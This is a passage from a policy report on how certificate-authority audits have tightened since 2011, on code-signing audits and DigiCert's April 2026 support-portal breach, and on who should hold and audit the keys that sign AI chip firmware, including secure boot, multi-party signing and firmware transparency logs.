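Audits are a poor way to find mis-issued certificates, and browser makers would lose little if auditors stopped checking for malformed fields by hand. Auditors could better spend the time on what no log contains: whether anyone made the verification phone call, who can reach the signing server, and whether the key in the certificate is the one the CA generated. Nobody knows how well they do this now, because the number of such faults is unknown.

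## How root programs tightened audit rules

Browser makers have changed their requirements for auditors many times since DigiNotar failed in 2011. Mozilla's *CA/Root Store Policy Archive* lists 16 versions of Mozilla's policy since February 2011. Most of the audit changes either gave auditors something new to check or made it harder for a CA to leave something out. The failure each change addresses is easier to identify than the change's effect, because logs, linters and automatic issuance arrived in the same years.

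| In force from | Change | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | Baseline Requirements, with audits against them from 2013 | No common minimum for ordinary website certificates |
| January 2013 | Network security rules | Weak networks like DigiNotar's |
| August 2013 | Status servers must not return "good" for certificates the CA never issued | DigiNotar's false replies |
| July 2017 | Partners may no longer check domains | CrossCert and Symantec's other partners |
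| October 2019 | Software checks that audit statements name every intermediate | Intermediates that auditors had left out |
| July 2022 | CAs must disclose even name-constrained intermediates | Intermediates missing from the shared database |
| March 2025 | Audit reports must list keys that CAs hold in reserve | Keys that exist before their certificates do |
| July 2027 | Detailed controls reports | Opinions that reveal little of the auditor's work |

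### New criteria after DigiNotar

The CA/Browser Forum adopted the Baseline Requirements in November 2011, two months after DigiNotar's bankruptcy. That is probably too soon for the whole document to have been a response to the break-in, but two later changes look like direct responses. Network security rules took effect in January 2013. A rule on status servers followed that August, according to the Forum's revision history. DigiNotar's server had reported a certificate as valid despite having no record of it. An auditor can test for this fault in a minute by asking the server about a made-up serial number.

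The new criteria came with new audits. The PKI Consortium dates the second set of yearly audit criteria, for Extended Validation certificates, to 2007 and the third to 2013.

Some evidence suggests that the network rules changed what auditors report. Audit findings in early 2026 included missed vulnerability scans, and Deloitte criticised the scans at Symantec's Mexican partner. Before 2013, an auditor who found such problems could have cited only a general criterion. But EY Hong Kong audited WoSign against these rules and missed four-year-old software, so a precise rule helps only if the auditor tests compliance with it.

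Audit rules for key ceremonies, in which CAs create their root keys, took effect slowly because existing roots were exempt. According to Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, an auditor had to witness the creation of root keys for Extended Validation from 2006, and the Baseline Requirements extended this to all website roots in 2012. Browsers could still trust an older root for years afterward, even if no auditor had witnessed the creation of its key. Since July 2026, Mozilla has accepted new roots only if the CA generated the key within the previous five years.

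### Unbroken periods and keys in reserve

Mozilla's *Complete Audit History* says a CA needs period-of-time audits at least once a year, from when it creates its key until Mozilla no longer trusts that key. DigiNotar's WebTrust opinion was more than two years old when the intruder broke in, which this rule would not allow today.

The rule against gaps between audit periods is easy to enforce because anyone can compare the end of one period with the start of the next. Camerfirma's 25-day gap was found this way and became one of Mozilla's reasons for dropping the company. However, an unbroken series of audits proves only that an auditor was responsible for every day. Auditors can still miss problems, as they did when eMudhra's weak keys passed two yearly audits.

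For audit periods beginning after 15 March 2025, Mozilla also wants the audit report to identify "parked" keys, which a CA has generated but not yet put to use. The rule could have helped at eMudhra, where the eight sound keys had no certificates. An auditor who listed the reserve keys from the device itself, not from the company's paperwork, would have found two keys for each of the eight CAs. Either nobody made such a list or nobody asked about the duplicates. If eMudhra's two audit cycles were consecutive, the second must have begun after the rule took effect.

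### Every intermediate that could issue

Symantec and Sectigo both chose audits for their intermediates based on intended use, so they left out some intermediates that could have issued website certificates. Browser makers now base audit requirements on what an intermediate could issue.

In 2013, the CA/Browser Forum exempted "technically constrained" intermediates from outside audits. The Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 66 Meeting in Warsaw, Poland* (2025) record that a Chrome representative criticized the exemption in October 2025 for making the system less transparent and more complicated. By his count, 12 of the 1,719 intermediates that Chrome trusted had name constraints, and nine of the 12 shared one key. They accounted for about 150 unexpired certificates. When Dean Coclin of DigiCert asked why so small a group had attracted attention, the Chrome representative answered that the issue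 was risk, not numbers. The small numbers also support his position, since ending the exemption would hurt hardly anyone. Participants broadly supported the change.

Browser makers can't enforce a rule about what an intermediate is capable of unless they know the intermediate exists. Mozilla has required CAs to disclose name-constrained intermediates in CCADB since July 2022, and the Chrome Root Program added a requirement to disclose intermediates there in version 1.4 of its policy in March 2023.

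### Software that reads audit statements

CCADB includes a program called Audit Letter Validation, which automates the tedious work of checking public audit statements, known as audit letters.

1. The CA records each of its intermediates in CCADB and supplies its latest audit statements.
2. The auditor has listed the CA certificates in scope, each with its 64-character fingerprint.
3. The program looks in the statement for the fingerprint of each recorded intermediate.
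4. It flags any that it can't find.

If a CA has recorded 40 intermediates and the audit statement lists only 39, the program immediately flags the missing one, which a person comparing 40 strings of 64 characters might well miss. The program also flags fingerprints in the wrong format, but it can't check whether the auditor did any work on the listed intermediates.

IdenTrust, an American CA, was one of the first to see the results. Its staff, posting as roots (2019) in *IdenTrust*, reported that Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla had announced the check for intermediates on 8 October 2019 and that they found 14 intermediates flagged the same day. IdenTrust said there was no security problem. It closed its own Bugzilla entry on 16 October because it considered the gaps a reporting oversight, but Ryan Sleevi reopened it.

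The 14 fell into four groups:

- Five were re-signed versions of CA certificates that the reports did list.
- Four belonged to Let's Encrypt, whose intermediates IdenTrust had cross-signed. IdenTrust first blamed the format of the fingerprints. When Wayne Thayer questioned this, it admitted that they were missing from the Baseline Requirements report.
- Three appeared in one of IdenTrust's two reports but not in the other. IdenTrust said that one of them could not issue website certificates, Sleevi pointed out that it could, and IdenTrust agreed.
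- Two had a separate arrangement with Mozilla, under which auditors confirmed each year that they had issued no website certificates.

IdenTrust said its auditors had tested the intermediates missing from the Baseline Requirements report. Sleevi replied that the public had no way to verify this, and that the next year's audit would not help because it would cover only that year. IdenTrust promised corrected reports by 5 November. Its explanation may be true, but IdenTrust had already been wrong about two of the groups, and both errors came out only because somebody questioned it.

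Rob Stradling, by then at DigiCert's competitor Sectigo, noticed the DigiCert problem and on 2 July 2020 posted a link to a list of CAs with inconsistent audits. DigiCert confirmed that six of its intermediates had issued Extended Validation certificates without appearing in its Extended Validation audit reports. The intermediates dated from August 2013 to February 2018, and about 50,000 certificates were affected.

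Rowley, of DigiCert, traced the error to an internal policy that limited the audit list to intermediates DigiCert planned to use for Extended Validation certificates. The people who followed the policy usually also reviewed it. Each year's list started from the previous year's, so an omission carried over. However, the auditor sampled from all the Extended Validation certificates DigiCert had issued, regardless of intermediate. The auditor may therefore have tested certificates from the six omitted intermediates, and could have noticed the omission by comparing the issuer on each sampled certificate with the list in the report.

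DigiCert decided to revoke the certificates within five days, although it later delayed some because of the pandemic and one customer's because of a court order. A participant in the Bugzilla entry called the deadline "draconian" for a mistake in an audit report. Another answered that outsiders can't tell a missing audit from a severe security breach. That is true, but nine months earlier IdenTrust had been allowed to send corrected reports for much the same fault. The revocations placed a heavy burden on customers because of an error that DigiCert's auditor could perhaps have resolved with a letter. DigiCert removed the cause by having its database generate the auditors' list in a format the validation program could read.

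These cases are the clearest successes among the rule changes. Neither omission required skill to find, and auditors had signed reports containing both.

### Taking domain checks away from partners

In July 2017, six months after CrossCert's certificates came to light, the CA/Browser Forum stopped registration authorities from checking domains, rather than requiring better audits of their work. The same month, Mozilla limited CAs to a list of ten ways to check a domain.

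This was better than auditing the partners more strictly, because when a CA does the check itself, there are no partner records for an auditor to miss. But it covers only domains, so partners can still check who a customer is, as Hongkong Post's do. In its December 2026 text, the CA/Browser Forum still promises "more formal and comprehensive audit requirements for delegated functions" in a future version.

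### Incidents and detailed reports

The rule that audit statements must list incidents followed the dispute over Comodo's 2018 audits. It brings known failures to the auditor's attention but can't uncover one that nobody has reported.

Mozilla wants detailed controls reports to cover the boundaries of the audited systems, the CA's controls, the auditor's tests and their results, and any exceptions.

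In WebTrust's model for such a report, the *Report on Description of its Certification Authority System*, the section on tests and results takes up about 170 pages, 20 of them on the life cycle of the CA's own keys. The services listed in the model include moving keys between locations or systems, so a report on eMudhra in this form should have had to describe how the auditor tested the transfer. The auditor gives a separate opinion on whether the controls were well designed and whether they worked.

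The model keeps some weaknesses of the ordinary report. The auditor still gives only reasonable assurance. A CA can also leave out intermediates run by other organisations that have their own audits, which is why Symantec's and Camerfirma's main reports omitted much of what went wrong. Reports under this model are restricted to people who understand the system, such as customers, browser makers and regulators, so volunteers like Stradling and Andrew Ayer would not see them.

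Mozilla expects to read these reports only when it has a reason, such as an incident or an application, so most of the benefit would have to come from CAs and auditors taking more care because Mozilla might ask. CAs seem unsure what to write. Their survey answers mostly asked for examples and guidance (Wilson 2026, *MRSP 3.1*). They have time to work this out, because the first audit year under the rule starts on or after 1 July 2027 and the first reports are unlikely to appear before the second half of 2028.

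### The rules at the end of 2026

CAs have to follow the common documents and each browser maker's own policy.

| Document | Version | Date | Main terms on audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Requirements | 2.3.2 | 3 December 2026 | Unbroken yearly audits under WebTrust or ETSI |
| CCADB policy | 2.1 | In force 20 March 2026 | Statements must name every CA certificate in scope, all findings and all incidents |
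| Chrome Root Program Policy | 1.8 | 2026 | Full audits for website intermediates; self-audits for those that can't issue website certificates |
| Mozilla Root Store Policy | 3.1 | In force 1 July 2026 | Reserve keys in audit reports; detailed controls reports from July 2027 |

A draft Apple policy that the CA/Browser Forum discussed in March 2026 would require any intermediate certificate created after 1 July 2026 to have a single purpose, such as websites or email. This would make a CA less likely to put an intermediate in the wrong audit. Microsoft still makes its exception for government CAs with equivalent audits.

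Neither of the two notable steps Google has taken since Wayne reported eMudhra's keys in October 2026 changes what an auditor must do. In November, the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates under eMudhra's remaining root. Google said the company had not convincingly proved that the risk was limited to the known weak keys, so it evidently did not regard two passed audits as proof.

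The other step is a restriction on keys. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) reports that from 15 March 2027 Chrome plans to reject any website certificate with a CA above it that uses a key on the P-256 curve. About one in four unexpired certificates has such a CA above it, though nearly all will expire before the deadline. Hurst discusses the plan alongside the move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. The plan would not have blocked eMudhra's keys, which were on the larger P-384 curve that Chrome will still accept.

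### Better audits or better machinery

Some people credit stricter audits for improvements since 2011, and others credit shorter certificate lifetimes, automation and public logs. Shorter lifetimes reduce how long an unnoticed, wrongly issued certificate can be used, however good the CA's auditor is. According to Help Net Security's *IT bosses are confident they've found the certificates they don't know about* (2026), the maximum lifetime of a website certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 in March 2029, about an eighth of the 398-day limit.

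Browser makers also seem to rely more on automation. Since March 2025, Mozilla has required CAs with new website roots to show that they can issue certificates automatically. Mozilla (2026) responded to that winter's incidents mainly by recommending automated checks, such as comparing what CAs issue with what they disclose. At the Warsaw meeting, Chrome's representative proposed ending domain checks by telephone in March 2027 and by email in March 2028, which would remove the need to audit them.

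But it is too early to say that short certificate lifetimes have helped much. The maximum fell to 200 days only recently, and in a survey of 500 IT leaders for Sectigo, which sells certificates, about 61% said they had automated no more than half of their renewals. Shorter lifetimes also don't protect against a stolen or guessable CA key, because the attacker can sign a new certificate every day. Automation would not have helped eMudhra either, because a script had damaged its keys.

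It is most reasonable to divide the credit by type of failure. Logs, linters and shorter certificate lifetimes probably deserve most of the credit for reducing the harm from faulty certificates. Audits are more likely to account for any gain in the safety of CAs' networks and key ceremonies, though a very serious fault at eMudhra still got past the tighter rules. The validation program is harder to classify because it checks audits automatically, and it may have improved them with less effort than any new criterion.

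### Data that could separate the two

Comparing incident counts before and after each rule won't show whether it worked, because a new rule creates new ways to fail. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026), a notice from the Czech academic network, begins its account of a July 2026 incident at the Greek CA HARICA with a Chrome rule that had taken effect a month earlier. Most rules also applied to every CA from the same date, so they left no unaffected group for comparison.

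Knowing when each fault began, as well as when it was found, would help show whether stricter audits work. If they do, faults that outsiders can't see should last for less time after a rule change, but if the gains come from logs and linters, only faults that outsiders can see should. CAs already give a timeline in their incident reports, but the label for who found the fault is unreliable, so someone would have to read the reports and reclassify them.

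CAs start their audit years on different dates, so the rule on detailed controls reports will apply to some in July 2027 and to others up to a year later. Researchers could compare the two groups' audit findings during that year. Each group probably has a few dozen CAs at most, which is enough to show a large effect but not a small one.

A second audit of the same year would be the most direct way to measure how many faults an audit misses. If one firm reports 20 faults at a CA and another, working independently, reports 15, 10 of which are on the first firm's list, then the first firm found two-thirds of the faults the second reported. If it also found two-thirds of all the faults, the total is about 30. The true total is probably higher, because two firms that use the same criteria tend to overlook the same things. Mozilla can already order a second audit when the first is inadequate, and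 it would learn more about auditors by also ordering a few at CAs chosen at random.

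## Audits of authorities that certify software signers

Most of the public record on CA audits concerns website certificates, but some of the same CAs also certify software publishers. Certifying publishers is the audited CA work most like firmware signing, because in both cases a computer checks a signature before it runs code. But a chip maker that signs its own firmware is in the publisher's position, not the CA's, and the audits deal with the publisher's key only indirectly.

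### What a code-signing certificate vouches for

Suppose a small company sells a bookkeeping program for Windows.

1. The company generates a key pair on a hardware token, a small device that signs without releasing the private key.
2. A CA checks that the company exists and that the person asking for the certificate may act for it. It then signs a certificate that pairs the company's name with its public key. For an Extended Validation (EV) certificate, the checks are stricter.
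3. When the program is ready, the company computes its digest, signs the digest with the private key, and attaches the signature and the certificate to the program.
4. The company can also get a signed timestamp, normally from the CA, which shows that the signature already existed while the certificate was valid.
5. A customer's computer checks the signature, follows the chain of certificates up to a root that Windows trusts, and can show the customer the company's name.

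Code signing certificates identify "only the publisher of software", according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), and the certificate authority (CA) never sees the programs being signed. The publisher can sign any number of programs with the same key, so a thief who gets control of the key can sign malware in the publisher's name.

### The rules and the matching audit

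The CA/Browser Forum took much longer to agree on rules for certifying software signers than for certifying websites. According to its *Ballot CSC-1*, members started drafting in February 2013, a vote to adopt the draft failed in December 2015, and the Forum formed a new working group in March 2019. The first rules took effect that August, almost eight years after the Forum adopted the Baseline Requirements for websites.

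A CA can choose either a WebTrust or an ETSI audit. If it chooses WebTrust, it now needs an audit against the general, code signing and network security criteria. The rules on audit periods and reporting deadlines are much the same as for website certificates. As with website certificates, the CA must also check a 3% sample of its certificates itself, but for code signing the share rises to 6% if a registration authority made the final checks on the applicants.

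An archived page shows that Microsoft required a code-signing audit from every CA whose root could certify software signers. A CA that no longer issued such certificates could ask Microsoft to change the root's settings. Basing the requirement on what a root could certify avoids the mistake Symantec and Sectigo made when they chose audits by intended use.

The scope of a code-signing opinion depends on which services the CA runs. In GlobalSign's *Independent Auditor's Report WebTrust for CAs*, the auditor did not test the criteria for services that sign on publishers' behalf, because GlobalSign does not run one. The auditor used version 3.7 of the WebTrust criteria, and the Forum's rules have since reached version 3.11.

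The next table shows how far the required audits reach.

| Task | Who does it | What an auditor must examine |
|---|---|---|
| Checking who the publisher is | CA or its partner | The checks |
| Protecting the CA's key | CA | The CA's controls |
| Keeping the publisher's key in hardware | Publisher | Whether the CA obtained evidence of it |
| Keeping the publisher's key at a signing service | Service | The service's controls |
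| Deciding which files to sign | Publisher | Nothing |

As an exception to the first row, a CA may let a company approve further EV certificates for itself, and the company doesn't need an audit of that work.

### The publisher's own key

Before June 2023, the buyer of an ordinary code-signing certificate only had to promise to protect the key. An uncertified USB token was acceptable if the buyer kept it apart from the signing computer between sessions. CAs now have to make sure that the buyer generates, stores and uses the key in certified hardware, and the Forum gives them seven ways to do so.

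A CA has some strong ways to check that a publisher's signing key is protected in a hardware token. The CA can ship a token with the key already on it, or the publisher can send proof, signed with the token maker's key, that the token created the private key and that the key can't be exported from it. But the CA may also accept an IT audit carried out by the publisher's own staff. In that case, the WebTrust auditor confirms only that the CA holds a document in which the publisher vouches for itself. KPMG's review of the audit reports on Symantec's partners had the same weakness.

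Certified hardware also can't check whether it is signing a genuine update or malware. A thief can't copy the key, but someone who controls the company's signing computer can get the token to sign anything, much as DigiNotar's intruder got the HSM to sign certificates. The Forum deals with this by contract. The publisher promises to keep its network secure, not to sign malware, and to ask for revocation promptly if someone misuses the key. The CA promises that it gave the publisher instructions for storing the key. No outside auditor has to check whether the publisher keeps its promises.

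Auditors see more when a publisher leaves its key with a signing service. For audit periods starting after 30 June 2024, such a service needs its own audit, and it must tell the CA if it learns that it has signed malware. *Simplifying Code Signing for Windows Apps* (annilayan, 2026) announced in January that Microsoft's managed signing service was generally available to Windows developers. These services reduce the risk that a publisher will mishandle its key. But if an intruder submits a malicious update through the publisher's account, the service will sign it, and an auditor may find nothing wrong with the service's controls.

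### How often attackers use valid certificates

Stealing publishers' keys and certificates is an established method of attack. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020, last revised October 2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists several attackers who signed malicious programs with stolen certificates, including the hacking groups BlackTech and Kimsuky and those behind a campaign called APT41 DUST. The entry does not record how often this happens.

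An appendix to the CA/Browser Forum's rules is supposed to name every region where more than 5% of code-signing certificates are associated with signed malware, so that CAs can check applicants from there more carefully. The appendix names none. Either no region exceeds 5%, or nobody keeps the list up to date, and the rules don't indicate which.

DigiCert said researchers regularly report misused code-signing certificates to it, which suggests that such abuse is at least common enough to be routine. In April 2026, several of these reports were the first signs that an attacker had obtained certificates through DigiCert's own systems, but its support staff initially handled them as ordinary cases.

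### The attack on DigiCert in April 2026

DigiCert described the attack in Mozilla Bugzilla entry 2033170. Steve Gibson read most of DigiCert's final report aloud on a podcast, and his company, GRC, published the transcript.

1. On 2 April, someone posing as a customer contacted DigiCert's support staff by chat and sent a malicious file disguised as a screenshot. Security software blocked four attempts, but a fifth infected a support analyst's computer.
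2. DigiCert found the infection the next day, cleaned the machine and concluded that it had contained the attack.
3. On 4 April, the attacker infected a second analyst's computer in the same way. It had no protective software, so nothing raised an alarm.
4. DigiCert's support portal let analysts see an account as the customer would. The attacker used this view to read one-time codes for EV code-signing certificates that DigiCert had approved but customers had not yet collected.
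5. The attacker used the codes to collect the certificates.
6. DigiCert discovered the second infected computer on 14 April and had revoked 60 certificates by 17 April.

The attacker had obtained 27 of the 60 certificates that DigiCert revoked. DigiCert revoked the other 33 as a precaution because it couldn't confirm that the customers controlled them. Researchers reported malware signed with certificates in the names of Lenovo, Kingston and other hardware companies. According to Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026), the malware belonged to a family called Zhong Stealer, which others have linked to cryptocurrency theft.

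The attacker did not need DigiCert's signing keys and never touched them. An attacker at e-Tugra might not have needed the signing keys there either, because the exposed systems handled customers and applications. The rule on hardware tokens did not stop the DigiCert attacker. The new key is generated on a token plugged into the computer of whoever enters the one-time code, so the attacker's keys were presumably in proper hardware that belonged to the attacker.

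### Who noticed, and the causes DigiCert gave

DigiCert received the first outside report on 5 April, the day after the second infection. It learned of 11 of the 27 certificates from reports that linked them to malware. It found the other 16 itself by reviewing what the attacker had done in the portal and which internet addresses had collected certificates, but it began that search only because outside reports kept coming. NewMaxx (2026), in *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise*, points out that DigiCert's finding of 3 April was wrong and that DigiCert couldn't see why until an outsider supplied the evidence. DigiCert itself listed as luck the help of one researcher who kept discussing the pattern with its support team.

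DigiCert gave four main causes:

- Protective software was set too weakly on the first computer and missing from the second.
- The portal showed analysts more than they needed for their work.
- DigiCert treated the one-time codes as ordinary order data, although anyone who had a code for an approved order could collect the certificate.
- Members of the public could send support staff almost any type of file.

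DigiCert also admitted that after finding the first infection it had not checked the other computers that had received the same files. Help Net Security notes that DigiCert corrected its account of the second computer, which had first said that the protective software might have been absent, degraded or not reporting. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack* quotes the company as saying it found no evidence of misuse of its other internal systems.

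DigiCert dated each revocation back to the day it had issued the certificate. Backdating matters more for software than for websites because a timestamped signature can remain valid after the certificate expires. The 460-day limit on code-signing certificates, in force since March 2026, therefore does little about malware that a thief has already signed. Backdating the revocation can invalidate all the certificate's signatures, although computers differ in how they check.

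Microsoft's response shows how disruptive a broader measure could be. On 30 April, an update meant to help its Defender security software detect the malware wrongly flagged two of DigiCert's root certificates. Defender removed them from some computers, which would have made Windows distrust every program signed under those roots. Hanspal (2026) wrote for DigiCert in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware* that Microsoft had confirmed the error and released a fix.

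### Whether an audit could have found the weaknesses

A yearly audit was unlikely to catch the attack itself, because outsiders exposed it within days, but the weaknesses were much older. DigiCert had set up the second computer more than three years earlier, before its available logs began, so the computer may have lacked protective software through several audits. An auditor could have compared a list of support staff's computers with a list of those reporting to the security software. Auditors do simple tests like this well, and if the computers were in scope, the audits probably missed the problem.

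The exposed codes are closer to a problem that auditors did not ask about. The Forum requires multi-factor authentication, meaning more than a password, for accounts "capable of directly causing certificate issuance". DigiCert had similarly defined privileged access mainly as direct access to the CA, so the portal view did not get the security reviews that privileged accounts get. An auditor who accepted this definition would have had little reason to examine the portal. One who started from the Forum's broader requirement for safeguards against unauthorised issuance might have asked who besides the customer could obtain a certificate, which would have led to the help desk. The same question would have helped with the testers' tool at Symantec.

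Sampling would not have helped, because the 27 orders came from real customers and DigiCert had approved them before the attacker collected the certificates. Even an auditor who read all 27 files would have found the right company and the right approvals.

Published opinions make it hard to tell whether a help desk is in scope. CertiPath (2026) published a clean WebTrust opinion, dated six weeks before the attack, on CAs that it operates with DigiCert. The accountant accepted both companies' claims but gave no assurance about services beyond their CA operations in California and Utah. The opinion does not concern code signing, but similar wording in a code-signing report would not show whether a support analyst's computer counted as part of CA operations.

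If DigiCert's audit year began shortly before the attack, the audit report covering it could appear as late as the summer of 2027. Under CCADB's rules, the report should list the incident, and its findings will show whether the auditor considered the missing software and the exposed codes breaches of the criteria.

### Detection without a public log

Chrome rejects new website certificates that lack proof of public logging. The Forum's code-signing rules don't require certificates to contain such proof, so if Windows demanded it today, it would reject certificates that fully comply. Lenovo therefore can't rely on public logs to find every new code-signing certificate issued in its name, as it can for its websites.

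A certificate log would have helped only a little in DigiCert's case. The customers had ordered these certificates, so the entries would have looked correct. A customer would have become suspicious only after noticing that a certificate existed before anyone had collected it.

A public log of signed files would be more useful. Each entry would hold a file's digest and the certificate behind the signature, and the publisher could compare the entries with a list of its own releases. Any digest it didn't recognise would be a reason to investigate, whether a thief had stolen the certificate, copied the key or taken over the signing computer. Computers would have to refuse unlogged files, since an attacker would otherwise leave the malware out of the log.

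For now, detection usually depends on a researcher finding a malicious file, looking up the certificate and telling the CA. This worked at DigiCert because the attacker used the certificates in a campaign that several researchers were following. Someone who signed one program and sent it to one victim would be much less likely to be discovered, and neither the CA nor its auditor would have any record of the file.

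## Assurance for a signer of AI chip firmware

No CA auditor examines what a chip maker decides to sign, just as none examines what a software publisher decides to sign. This matters more for AI chip firmware than for a bookkeeping program, because several researchers and lawmakers want to build controls on AI into the firmware.

Suppose a government lets a company sell chips to a foreign data centre on condition that the chips can report where they are. Firmware on the chip produces the report, so anyone who can sign firmware can make the chip run a version that always gives the approved location.

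### How a chip decides what to run

A chip with a feature called secure boot checks its firmware every time it starts.

1. The maker generates a key pair and keeps the private key in an HSM. During manufacture, it fixes the public key, or a digest of it, in the chip's permanent memory.
2. Engineers build a firmware image, the file that the chip will load. The maker signs the image's digest with the private key.
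3. When the chip starts, permanent code checks the signature against the public key and refuses to load an image that fails.
4. The chip also compares the image's version number with a counter that can only go up. This "rollback protection" stops an owner from reinstalling old firmware that lacks a new rule or has a known hole.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats rollback protection as critical to any firmware-based rules that change over time. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, quotes an NVIDIA product brief that lists secure boot, rollback protection and a way to revoke keys as features of the H100 chip.

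An attacker doesn't always need the signing key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes voltage glitching, in which the attacker disturbs the chip's power supply during the signature check so that an invalid signature passes. This takes physical work on each chip, whereas a stolen key works on every chip that accepts it.

### Who would hold the key

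Petrie proposes offline licensing, in which a regulator signs small files that each let one chip run for a certain number of clock cycles. His example licence allows 10^15 cycles, or about six days at two billion cycles a second. When the licence runs out, the chip stops until it gets another. Petrie would not let chip makers decide who gets licences, because they have a conflict of interest.

The chip checks each licence with the regulator's public key, which Petrie would store inside the firmware. The maker signs the firmware, so the regulator's control depends on the maker's key. Someone with that key could sign firmware that contains a different regulator's key or omits the licence check. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping the licence provider's public key in memory that nobody can modify. That would stop anyone from replacing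 the key, but not from removing the check if the checking code is ordinary firmware.

Petrie and Aarne propose dividing the power to sign firmware updates among several parties. Their design, flexHEG, adds a separate processor that checks an AI chip's work against agreed rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists possible rules, such as limits on a chip's location or on the computing power used to train a model. The processor would accept an update only if enough of the named parties had signed it. For example, four out of six governments might have to sign, so a thief would need four keys. An update could also change who approves the next one.

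*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adapts this for treaties. Every approver has to sign a new version, which expires after, say, three months. A majority can extend the current version, so no single approver can stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

Other proposals rely on the maker, at least at first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends using firmware updates to make chips report their location and require periodic authorisation from the compute provider. The maker would presumably still sign the updates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that countries might not trust the maker, and suggests revoking keys to transfer the power to approve firmware to a chosen verifier. This would work only if the chip could accept a key other than the maker's.

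### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring some security mechanism on exported AI chips, though not necessarily one in firmware. A draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would have required a mechanism that permits location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a version of the bill on 26 March (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

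In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, that would give the Commerce Department more choice. The department could accept on-site audits, a reliable company's statement that it still controls the chips, location checks through software or firmware, or other mechanisms. The text covers only data-centre chips outside the United States. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch or any location check that needs new hardware, and it does not mention the keys that sign firmware. The department would have to study how easily someone could tamper with possible mechanisms, but its first report on that would not be due for two years.

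In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal experience, criticised the Act's March version for calling inspections "periodic" when they should be random or at very short notice. Otherwise a smuggler can move things before the inspectors arrive. CAs also know roughly when their auditors will come. Rehman calculated that, in the worst case, improved mechanisms might not be compulsory until about four years after the Act passes.

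*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scandal over NVIDIA's chief executive strengthened support for putting chip restrictions into the annual defence bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed, gave it on 3 December. Congress had not yet released or voted on the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

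NVIDIA has introduced its own checks. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA will require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which already covers more than 100,000 chips. NVIDIA says the software verifies a chip's integrity using a company service and reference manifests, which describe what genuine firmware should look like. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reports that, according to NVIDIA, the software only observes and can't switch chips off.

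Comparing the firmware with NVIDIA's manifests should catch a customer who alters the firmware. It might also catch a thief who has the signing key but can't change the manifests. But NVIDIA signs the firmware, writes the manifests and runs the service that compares them, so the check gives outsiders little protection against NVIDIA itself or an insider with access to all three.

### Three claims an outsider may want checked

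Someone who asks whether a chip's firmware is trustworthy may want to know whether only the maker can use the signing key, whether the maker signed only firmware it had approved, or whether the firmware does what the maker says. A yearly audit addresses these questions to different degrees.

| Claim | What a yearly audit can examine | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| The key is safe | How the maker generated the key, who can reach the HSM, and whether staff review the access records | Whether someone misused or copied the key between visits |
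| The maker signed only approved firmware | Whether each recorded signature has a matching approval | Whether the records are complete |
| The firmware does what the maker says | Whether the maker reviewed and tested each release | Whether the code contains a flaw or a back door |

An auditor should do better on the second claim at a chip maker than at a CA. If a maker signs 300 images a year, including test versions, the auditor can check all 300 instead of a sample. The auditor could still miss a signature that nobody recorded. If the HSM counts its signatures and the count has risen by 304 that year, the maker has to explain the four unrecorded signatures.

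The auditor would also have to find every copy of the key. Petrie and Aarne point out that proving someone signed an update is easy, because the signature is the proof. Proving that someone did not sign one would probably take evidence from every device that holds the private key, including backups.

Checking what the firmware does requires people who read the code and attack it, which is different work from a WebTrust audit. Petrie wants auditors and hostile testers who don't work for the chip makers, because makers may care more about keeping costs low and not disturbing customers. He also warns that an attacker can use a single flawed release indefinitely on any chip whose version counter hasn't moved past it. Reviewing one release a year would therefore leave a large gap. Petrie and Aarne say auditors may find it harder to verify firmware on a proprietary chip than on a dedicated processor,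 which is one reason they want flexHEG to be open source.

### Firmware transparency, step by step

Firmware transparency is a public append-only log of signed firmware images, and chips or their inspectors reject any image that isn't in it.

1. The maker builds an image and computes its digest.
2. It sends the log the digest, the chip model and the version number, all under its signature. The image itself can stay private.
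3. The log operator adds the entry and returns a proof of inclusion, which takes up only about 640 bytes even in a log of a million entries.
4. Independent organisations, often called witnesses, also sign the root hash after checking that the log has only grown. This makes it hard for the operator to show one log to a chip and another to the public.
5. The maker sends the proof to customers along with the image.
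6. The chip, or somebody verifying the chip, checks the proof as well as the maker's signature.
7. The maker and others watch the log for entries that they can't match to a known release.

Either the chip or an outside verifier could do step 6. If the chip does it, the check has to be in the chip's permanent code. A firmware update could add the check to chips that customers already own, but a thief with the maker's key could sign firmware without it.

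An outside verifier is more practical for chips in use. The verifier asks the chip for a signed statement of which firmware it is running, then looks for that firmware's digest in the log. The chip needs a private key that its owner can't read, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also recommends. Permanent code must also compute the digest, since malicious firmware could otherwise report the digest of a good version.

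### Relatives already in use

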